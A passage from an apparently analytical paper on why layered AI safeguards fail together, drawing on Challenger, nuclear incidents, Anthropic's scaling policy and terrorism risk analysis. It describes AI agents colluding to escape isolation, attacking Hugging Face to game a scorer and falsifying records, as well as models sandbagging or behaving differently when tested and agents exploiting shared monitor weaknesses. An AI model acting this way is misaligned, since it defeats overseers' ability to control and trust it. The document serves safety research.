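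The difference between the last two columns is the covariance term. It is about two percentage points when the stress is present 10% or 90% of the time, and zero at 0% and 100%, where the failure probabilities don't vary. A developer who always works at the stressed level would find that the layers fail independently, and could correctly multiply their failure rates. But each layer would fail half the time, so the joint risk would be at its highest even though the failures were uncorrelated. Low correlation between layers means low joint risk only if their failure rates at the current level are also low.

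Because a developer knows something about the capability level it has chosen, it should use the failure probabilities for that level, not an average over all levels. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the O-rings' performance at 36°F mattered much more than their average performance across all weather.

Developers only partly know how capable a new model is, because capability tests can be wrong. If a developer intends to stay at the normal level but there is a 10% chance that the new model is at the stressed level, the joint failure probability is again 2.54%. The 10% now describes the developer's uncertainty about one model instead of how often storms arrive.

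### Tests that decide what gets released

A developer who releases only models that pass a test has not eliminated the stressed level, because the release rule also selects dangerous models that pass by mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are above the dangerous level, and the test passes every safe model and a fifth of the dangerous ones. The developer then releases 92 models, two of which are dangerous. The test misclassified only two of the 100 candidates, but the developer released both.

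As capability grows, more of the candidates will be dangerous. If 50 out of 100 are dangerous and the test is as accurate as before, the developer releases 60 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The dangerous share of released models has risen from about 2% to 17%. With the failure probabilities from the table, the chance that both layers fail rises from about 0.6% to 4.2%. A developer who assumed that every model that passed was safe would still report a 0.04% chance.

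Repeated testing can strengthen the selection. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each test and the developer runs three independent tests, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once. Changes to the model between tests help only if they make it less dangerous, not just more likely to pass. A model that behaves differently under test would raise the error rate further.

A test can also damage the protection it is meant to check. Before a shuttle flight, technicians tested the booster joints for leaks by pumping gas into the space between the O-rings. They later raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because they feared that the putty protecting the O-rings could hide a leak. According to the Presidential Commission, the higher pressure made the test more likely to blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the primary O-ring. Field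 joints showed O-ring problems on 14% of the flights tested at 50 pounds and 56% of those tested at 200, though few flights were tested at either pressure. The managers responsible for the boosters still treated the 200-pound test as a reason to believe it was safe to fly with some O-ring erosion.

### Safeguards as permission to scale

Confidence in a safeguard can lead a developer to build more capable models, just as a second engine led the captain in the earlier example to sail in worse weather. Some safety policies deliberately tie capability to safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original form of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy set capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not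 put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under such a rule, better protections allow a developer to build more capable models.

The rule is reasonable, since a developer should not scale without protections. But it means an analyst cannot work out the benefit of a new layer by adding it to the model and keeping capability fixed. In the two-level example, a third layer cuts the risk of total failure from 2.54% to 1.25%. If the developer responded by doubling the time spent at the stressed level to 20%, the risk would return to 2.5%, and the developer would have more capability but be no safer than before.

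The shuttle programme relied on its backup similarly. Boisjoly testified that the secondary O-ring's performance in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly despite erosion of the primary seal. He meant flights at temperatures within past experience. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion of a secondary O-ring in another kind of joint, the booster programme formally restricted launches. Its manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Because the programme had used the backup to help justify flying with a damaged primary, a condition that weakened both seals removed the justification for flying.

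### A stress that stays and grows

How long a stress lasts is a separate question from whether someone chose it. The cold at Cape Canaveral was going to pass whether or not NASA launched, but the faster steam at Quad Cities would continue for as long as Exelon kept the power up, and the fatigue damage accumulated. When operators reduced power at Unit 2 in May 2003, the moisture in the steam fell, suggesting less strain on the dryer, but the moisture stayed above normal because the dryer had already cracked.

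Released models usually remain available, and developers tend to follow them with more capable ones. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

Persistent stress changes the pattern of failures even when the average risk is the same. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts on the two layers, and there is a 10% chance of stress. If the stress varies like weather, so that each attempt has a separate 10% chance of meeting it, the probability that at least one attempt gets through is about 40%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the model is at the stressed level for all 20 attempts, the probability is about 11%. The expected number of successful attacks is about 0.5 in both cases, but if the model is at the stressed level throughout, the developer should expect five.

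A persistent stress can also be easier to learn about. After 20 unsuccessful attempts, the chance that the model is at the stressed level falls from 10% to about 0.04%. Data on rare storms accumulate far more slowly. This advantage depends on the developer noticing every successful attempt, the attempts being typical of future ones, and capability staying constant.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the next model may be more capable, and a good record against the old one is weak evidence of how the layers will perform against the new one. Thiokol's engineers had flight data down to 53°F and a forecast of 26°F. Exelon had experience from other plants, but nothing in it warned that its own dryers would resonate. In both cases, people were extrapolating beyond the range they knew.

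A developer can try to manage this with a safety margin, but nobody knows how large it should be. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing method with more general requirements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer to require between current models and a dangerous threshold. Smaller increases in capability would help because each new level would be closer to one the developer had already measured. But they would not rule out a failure that appears suddenly, as a resonance can when the flow rises.

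### Competition and the limits of choice

One developer's choice may not determine how much capability exists in the world. If a company stops and its competitors continue, people will soon be able to use equally capable models elsewhere. For that company, the general level of capability is then more like an outside stress, such as a rising sea, than something it can set.

Anthropic attributed its decision to drop its original pledge to pause to a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections moved ahead, those others would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".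 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In both cases, whether it must delay depends on what other companies do. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances,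 though the policy no longer requires it to.

Anthropic used that option on 30 November, when Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

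The pause is evidence that Anthropic could still choose to delay a release despite competition, though its room for choice may be narrow. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, but a single day's share price is weak evidence about the long-run effects of falling behind.

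The world stays below a given capability level only if every competing developer refuses to cross it, so each additional developer makes a crossing more likely. If five developers each independently refuse with probability 0.9, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Adding safeguard layers has the opposite effect, because a layered system fails only if every layer fails.

Developers' decisions are not really independent of one another. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead competitors to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic also induces others to race. If either is right, a developer's decisions change those of its competitors, so it would be a mistake to treat the competitors' progress as exogenous, even though no single company controls it.

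The chance that a company's filters and monitors fail on its own model depends mainly on that model's capability, which the company chooses. The company may have less control over the chance that any AI system anywhere causes a catastrophe, because that depends on the most capable poorly protected system, which may belong to someone else. A competitor's model can also make the company's filters more likely to fail if attackers use it to find ways past them.

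Governments could give the industry as a whole more control than any one company has. Amodei has proposed laws that would require developers to assess risks before training or internally deploying new frontier models, and would let regulators block models whose risks were unacceptable. Such laws would shift some of the choice about capability from individual companies to society. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

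### When AI helps to build AI

Developers may also lose some control over the pace of their own progress as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Present capability then helps determine future capability, whereas an ordinary storm doesn't help determine how strong later storms will be. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for this, which the company will consider crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define.

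In the policy's example, if a year of progress normally gave a ninefold "effective scale-up" from more computing power and more efficient algorithms together, doubling the speed would give something like an 81-fold scale-up. Anthropic plans to publish its regular risk reports every three to six months, with additional updates for some new models. If it kept to six months while progress doubled in speed, each regular report would have to cover a ninefold scale-up instead of a threefold one.

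Developers still decide whether to train and deploy models when AI research is automated, but each decision covers a larger increase in capability. A developer can respond by making these decisions more often or by slowing the use of AI to develop better AI. In November 2026, according to Scripps News, Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models. The wait is a choice about how quickly one model can contribute to the next. Capability would be outside its developer's control in a stronger sense only if AI systems could keep advancing without the developer's permission.

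### What choice requires of the model

Most questions about AI capability require a structural change to the model. A parameter change is enough, however, when a developer wants to know the risk from one AI model at a capability level the developer has measured and does not intend to change.

When an analysis will affect what the developer does next, the analyst needs to model the developer's decision as well as use new numbers. This applies to judging whether another layer of safeguards would reduce risk, or comparing two release rules. The model needs arrows to the decision from the test results, the safeguards and the actions of competitors. A forecast over several years also needs an arrow from present capability to future capability. Analysts already have methods for including decisions in risk models.

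The model of safeguard failure breaks down when a developer moves to a capability level at which nobody has measured how often the layers fail, not simply because the developer chose that level. Thiokol's managers made a similar move when they approved a launch below 53°F. An engineer cannot postpone an unprecedented storm, but a developer can hold back a new AI model until it has tested the layers against that model, if competitors leave enough time.

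## Capability can be directed against the safeguards

A developer who holds back a new model to test the layers against it must still decide which situations to test. An engineer checking how a pump withstands cold or vibration can test it under the conditions it is likely to meet. But an AI system, or a person using one, may look for the conditions in which the layers are weakest. If so, the past frequency of those conditions is a poor guide to how often they will arise in future.

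### Where the direction comes from

A flood is a passive stress. The water at Fukushima Daiichi would have run into the basements even if they had been empty.

Other hazards adapt to protections without having a goal. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, partly because a bacterium that survives one drug will usually die from another. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two resistances arise independently. In an infection of a billion bacteria, about a thousand will resist A and a thousand will resist B, but probably none will resist both, since only one in a trillion would.

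The calculation changes if a single mutation protects against both drugs, a common cause of failure that microbiologists call cross-resistance. If one bacterium in a hundred million carries it, about ten survive the treatment. They multiply after the drugs have killed the rest, so the treatment soon produces a population in which nearly every bacterium resists both drugs. Training an AI model can have a similar effect. If the developer rewards outputs that a monitor does not flag, training can strengthen any behaviour that the monitor misses, even if the model has no representation of the monitor.

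Bacteria evolving drug resistance cannot plan ahead. When two drugs are present together, a bacterium that resists only one dies before its descendants can acquire resistance to the other. A goal-directed system selects actions because they lead to an outcome, so it can take a first step that brings no benefit until the second. If a filter blocks the quickest way to finish its task, the system can bypass the filter as a step toward finishing, without any hostility to safeguards.

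In the fourth case, a person uses the system's skill to pursue their own goal. A model that would never work against a safeguard unprompted may still help someone who wants to. Dung and Mai allow for this even with Scientist AI, the design that pursues no goals of its own, because people could misuse a sufficiently capable version. The propensity part of a safety case offers little protection here, since it is the person who is trying to cause harm.

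In each of these cases, something besides capability is needed to direct it against the safeguards. Bacteria need variation and a treatment that some of them survive. A misuser needs a harmful aim and access to a system that will help. A goal-directed system needs a goal that the safeguard obstructs, which might come from its task or its training. It also needs freedom to act and information about where the layers are weak. Greater capability helps it gather and use that information, and might also tend to bring goals. Dung and Mai leave open whether agency is independent of capability or emerges almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems.

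### One shared weakness in ten situations

Suppose two layers, A and B, face ten situations, all equally likely in ordinary use. Only A handles one of them badly, only B handles another badly, and both handle a third badly.

| Situation | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
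| Average over all ten | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.018 |

Both layers miss 1.8% of the time, and the third situation accounts for nearly nine-tenths of those joint misses. An analyst who assumed the layers were independent would expect a rate of 1.1%.

An agent that always picks the third situation gets past both layers 16% of the time. Over ten independent tries, it has an 82.5% chance of getting through at least once, compared with about 17% for ten tries against the same layers in random situations.

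To do this, the agent has to know about both layers. If it had studied only A, it would pick the first situation, where A misses half the time, and would get past both layers on 1% of tries. That is a lower rate than if it had picked at random.

The agent's choice also affects which repairs are worth making. If the developer cuts A's miss rate in the first situation from 0.5 to 0.02, A's average miss rate falls by almost half, but the agent still gets through 16% of the time. Cutting B's miss rate in the third situation from 0.4 to 0.02 lowers B's average by less, but the agent can then get through at most 1% of the time.

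Very rare situations can matter even more. Suppose both layers always miss an eleventh situation, which comes up once in a million ordinary uses. It adds about 0.0001 percentage points to the ordinary rate of joint failure, and a test based on ordinary use would probably never include it. But an agent that knows of it and can bring it about will get past both layers every time.

In the earlier two-level example, the layers failed independently once the stress level was fixed. Fixing the capability level does not make them independent here. Suppose that, at one capability level, half of all attempts come from agents that have found the third situation and half from agents that meet situations at random. A and B each miss 25% of the attempts, but B misses 35% of those that A misses, because a miss by A is a sign that the agent has found the shared weakness. The analyst can restore independence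 by conditioning on the situation as well. But the agent now chooses the situation because of how the layers perform, so the model needs a new arrow from the layers' weaknesses, as far as the agent knows them, to the situation profile.

### Brown and Cox on terrorism

Risk analysts argued about this problem in the context of terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. A common version multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do. Ezell and colleagues defended such methods in 2010. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with an argument that has four premises:

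1. Attackers choose what to do using what they know, which may differ from what the defender knows.
2. Before choosing, they can learn more, perhaps including the results of the defender's own risk analysis.
3. The probability of each attack therefore depends on information that the defender may lack, and sometimes on the defender's published estimates.
4. Conventional risk assessment sets these probabilities from the defender's present information.

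Brown and Cox conclude that a conventional assessment can recommend poor defences even if its experts are unbiased and well calibrated. The first two premises do not hold for earthquakes, so the same methods can work there.

In the simplest example, experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads it, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard, and carries out the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks it puts first have no chance of happening. If the experts move the middle attack to the top, a different attack becomes the middle one and the attacker switches to it. However, this works only if the attacker sees the ranking. Analysts who knew the attacker's rule and kept their own forecast secret could predict the attack perfectly.

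Secrecy does not solve the problem in a second example, where an attacker must choose between targets A and B. Both sides know that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

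A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, because an attack there is more likely to succeed. If that prediction is right, protecting B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should put everything into B.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker turns to A, which offers a 0.3 chance of success. Heavy protection of B still saves 540,000 lives on average. Light protection of both now saves

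(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The conventional recommendation therefore leads to 36,000 more deaths on average. It would have been correct if the attacker's research had been less informative. For example, if research could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would be the better target whatever the attacker learned. The conventional analysis fails because this attacker is good at learning, an ability that AI could improve.

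Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because an attacker who could research both targets would call off the attack if neither would work. This means fewer attacks, but in their example it doesn't lower the chance of a successful one, which is 72% whether the attacker can research B alone or both targets. The chance is only 60% if the attacker can research neither.

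Historical records can also mislead a defender. In a third example, attackers have succeeded in 46% of type A attacks and 11% of type B attacks, so type A looks more dangerous. But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out most of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B works better for both groups, so a defender who strengthened the defences against type A would push attackers towards the more effective method. The logs of an AI system's filters could be misleading in a similar way if they pooled attempts by strong and weak models.

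### Whether the defender can still use probabilities

Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on the assessor's state of knowledge, and that terrorism does not differ from natural hazards in this respect. In the ten-situation example, a defender who does not know whether an agent has found the third situation can express that doubt as a probability, q. If the agent otherwise meets situations at random, the probability that both layers miss is

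(1 − q) × 1.8% + q × 16%

This gives 3.2% if q is 0.1 and 8.9% if q is 0.5. So a defender can assign probabilities to a directed attack, as Ezell and colleagues argue.

But q depends partly on what the defender does. If the developer repairs B in the third situation, both layers will miss there only 0.8% of the time. The agent would then move to the first or second situation, where it gets through 1% of the time, so an analyst who assumed it would keep trying the third would underestimate the risk at 0.8%. That error is small only because the layers have no other serious weakness in common. If a fourth situation had offered a 15% chance, the repair would have lowered the agent's success rate only from 16% to 15%.

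Ezell responded to the 2011 paper that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. This applies to the eleventh situation, which q does not cover if the agent has discovered it and the defender has never listed it. The defender could add a general allowance for unknown weaknesses, but would have little basis for choosing its size.

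The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the original paper, Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what an attacker may learn, for example with a decision tree. In the two-target case, an analyst who knows that the attacker can research target B will find the right defence using ordinary probabilities. Brown and Cox deny that experts who do not know what the attacker can find out can reliably supply those probabilities.

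In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probability in computer security against some specialists who thought that deliberate attacks were not a matter of chance. They argued that "deliberate" describes the mechanism of a failure, whereas probability describes the process by which failures occur. An attacker is uncertain about the system, and its owner is uncertain about the attacker, so new kinds of intrusion appear to the owner to arrive at random.

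Suppose an agent tries the ten situations at random until it gets past both layers, and then repeats whatever worked. Its first success takes about 55 tries on average, and the owner cannot predict when it will come, as Littlewood and Strigini maintain. There is an 87.5% chance that this success comes in the third situation, so the agent's next try succeeds about 14% of the time. That is nearly eight times the original rate, although neither the layers nor the agent's skill has changed.

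Littlewood and Strigini expect such a change after a novel intrusion, because attackers may exploit a known hole intensively until the owner fixes it. They also say that owners can collect plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds, but that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. For the crowds, a parameter change may be enough. The analyst replaces the ordinary situation profile with the one observed from the vandals. A new and highly capable AI agent is more like the hostile government, because its first serious attempt may have no precedent.

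### An objection to Dung and Mai

In a comment on the forum LessWrong about a Foom article covering Dung and Mai's study of shared failure modes, a reader argued that AI safety should learn only from fields that deal with an intelligent adversary. The commenter reasoned that such an adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures happen together, so studying whether they are correlated "doesn't matter". The commenter accepted that the analysis might help with current systems but criticised the paper for not stating that limit. A reply, apparently from the article's author, accepted the criticism.

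Failures can be independent in ordinary use and still coincide in an attack. Suppose two monitors each go down for one hour in every hundred, at unrelated times. Both are down for one hour in 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. An accident at a random hour would almost never happen while both were down. An agent that can tell when both are down, and can wait, can act during that hour. Brown and Cox describe such attackers by their patience, meaning how high the chance of success must be before they act. More patient attackers wait longer and succeed more often.

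Correlation still matters. In the ten-situation example, the agent's best chance is 16% because the layers share a weakness, and it would be about 1% if they did not. Dung and Mai were looking for shared weaknesses, and finding them matters more when an agent is looking too. The developer should pay less attention to the average correlation and more to the worst situation that the layers have in common. Dung and Mai treat deceptive alignment and collusion only as conditions that are present or absent, not as the work of an agent that inspects the layers before deciding what to do.

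Differences between layers can also make an attack take more work. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the thirteen groups of servers at the root of the Internet's naming system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each group must do about thirteen times as much work as for one. If all thirteen have the same defect, attacking them all takes little more work than attacking one. Redundancy protects against an intelligent adversary partly by multiplying the work an attack requires, and greater capability may make that work easier.

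The objection applies fully to an adversary that knows about every layer and can tell when each is weak, or weaken it, without alerting anyone. How capable an agent must be to do this depends on how well the developer has hidden, separated and watched the layers, so no single score on a capability test marks the threshold. A less capable agent may be able to find a shared weakness but not create one, and an analysis like Dung and Mai's is useful against such an agent. An even weaker agent may be unable to tell one situation from another, in which case the ordinary profile is a reasonable guide.

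### The Hugging Face incident

Events in July 2026 suggest that some AI systems can already search for weaknesses together. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a benchmark of computer-security problems, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that evaluate AI systems.

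An unintended flaw in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and the agents cooperated to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident fits the case of a goal-directed system that treats a safeguard as an obstacle. The separation between agents, the limits of the assigned task and the accuracy of the records all failed in the same episode, and a single aim connected these failures. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, although the investigators saw only small-scale falsification.

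Capability alone does not explain the incident, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not join in. Those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Some of the others may never have found the message board, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of the task. Training may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

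These agents fell well short of the adversary in the LessWrong objection. They put great effort into defeating a check on how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI had not implemented one. They also left a very large record of what they were doing. But the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An analyst who treated their attempts as independent would underestimate how quickly such a group can learn.

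One incident cannot show how often agents will behave like this, and the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no specific case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one. TEPCO did not face this risk of deception when it reconstructed the flooding at Fukushima Daiichi from water marks and instrument records.

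### Tests that a system can recognise

An AI system whose capability is directed against its safeguards can distort the evidence before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards. An engineer can heat a pump in a test chamber to learn how it will perform in a heatwave, because the pump responds to heat the same way in both places. An AI system may respond differently in a test if it can recognise that it is in one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

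Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models estimated whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The leading commercial models performed well above chance, and the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model recognised a test. It found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a different evaluation, one of Anthropic's models openly mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts. Such statements were extremely rare in the experiments in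 *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which treats their frequency as a lower bound on recognition because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In these experiments, a model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing this reasoning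 had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models controlling simulated robots, shows how hard such results are to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion might have made the model more careful, but a glaring hazard could also have caused both the suspicion and the caution. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and poured it.

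Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in real use:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate in contexts that resemble a test, and P_D is the rate in contexts that resemble deployment. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If other evidence suggests that the differential, P_T − P_D, is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

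They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose half of an evaluation's contexts resemble tests and half resemble deployment. One model shows a behaviour in every test-like context and never in the others, while a second shows it half the time in each kind. Both models score 50%, and running the same evaluation more often would not distinguish them. The evaluator has to compare the two kinds of context directly.

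If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, the effect on an evaluation's results depends on how often it suspects one. Suppose a model suspected a test in a fifth of evaluation episodes, behaved unsafely in 24% of those and 39% of the rest, and never suspected a test in real use. The evaluation would report an unsafe behaviour rate of 36% when the real rate was 39%, a modest error even if suspicion caused the whole difference in behaviour. The error could be much larger for a model that recognised nearly every test.

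Selective behaviour could also hide the shared weakness in the ten-situation example. An agent might avoid the third situation during tests, try the other nine equally often, and use only the third after release. In the tests, each layer would miss 7.3% of attempts, and both would miss 0.25%. This is less than the 0.54% expected if the layers failed independently, so they would appear to compensate for each other's weaknesses. After release, both would miss 16% of attempts, more than sixty times the rate measured in the tests.

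The developer could avoid this error by assigning the situations instead of letting the agent choose. That would expose the third situation if the developer had thought of it and the agent tried as hard as it would outside the test. Assigned tests can therefore give fairly direct evidence about the safeguard leg. They reveal less about propensity, which is what the agent does when it can choose. Evidence for the inability leg is also vulnerable, because an agent that deliberately underperforms in a capability test will appear unable to do things it can do. An agent that behaves differently in tests could weaken the evidence for all three legs at once.

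A system can produce this effect without having any goal. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that signs of an evaluation have become one of the inputs that affect models' behaviour, not that models are aware in any deep sense. Training could cause this by rewarding good conduct in settings that look like tests. But a goal-directed system could also exploit the difference, and the evaluator may be unable to tell from the results which kind of system produced them.

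*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. A failure in a test still shows that the layers can fail. If the evaluator knows which way the model's behaviour shifts in tests, the result can also bound the failure rate in real use. Without a limit on the size or direction of the shift, good test results provide no usable probability of failure after release, so the model of safeguard failure cannot be applied.

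## Measurements of whether AI safeguards fail together

The miss rates in the examples so far were invented, but two studies from 2026 measured how often real AI safeguards fail together. One used a fixed set of cases, and the other used attacks that adapted to each safeguard. In both, some cases were hard for several safeguards at once, much as a cold morning is hard on every O-ring.

### Rules and AI judges on a fixed set of actions

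An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so some developers check each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such checks on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that they should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were judges, AI models that read the action and return a verdict: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

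| Pair of layers | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Haiku missed about a tenth of all dangerous actions, but about half of those that Opus missed. The share of dangerous actions that both the rules and Opus missed was almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates.

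The result for the rules is less certain because it is based on seven actions. A true joint miss rate from about 0.5% to 2.6% would fit the data. Before the final data collection, Yang also set a test for declaring the rules independent of each judge. No pair passed it, so Yang claims only to have detected no dependence.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, for two of the three collections of actions. Its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

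Although the rules were independent, they were not reliable. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them. In the third, which covers cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9%. This higher miss rate came from a change in the situation profile, without anyone attacking the rules.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

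Yang summarises each stack by asking how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate, if each missed at the stack's typical rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is then

n = ln P(all layers miss) / ln g

Two independent layers that each miss with probability g both miss with probability g², so n is 2. If they always miss together, the joint probability is g and n is 1. For Haiku and Opus,

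n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32

The second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent layer would add. The rules and Opus score 2.06, above 2 because they both missed slightly fewer of the same actions than they would have if their misses were independent.

The minimum score is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 85.7%, complete overlap would still give a score of 1.87, which would make the layers look almost independent. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each score. The minimum is close to 1 for the two pairs in the table.

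A different measure suits panels of judges that vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The calculation uses φ, the correlation between two lists of errors, which is 1 if the lists match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation in that panel was 0.391. At that level, a panel of similar judges, however large, could not provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

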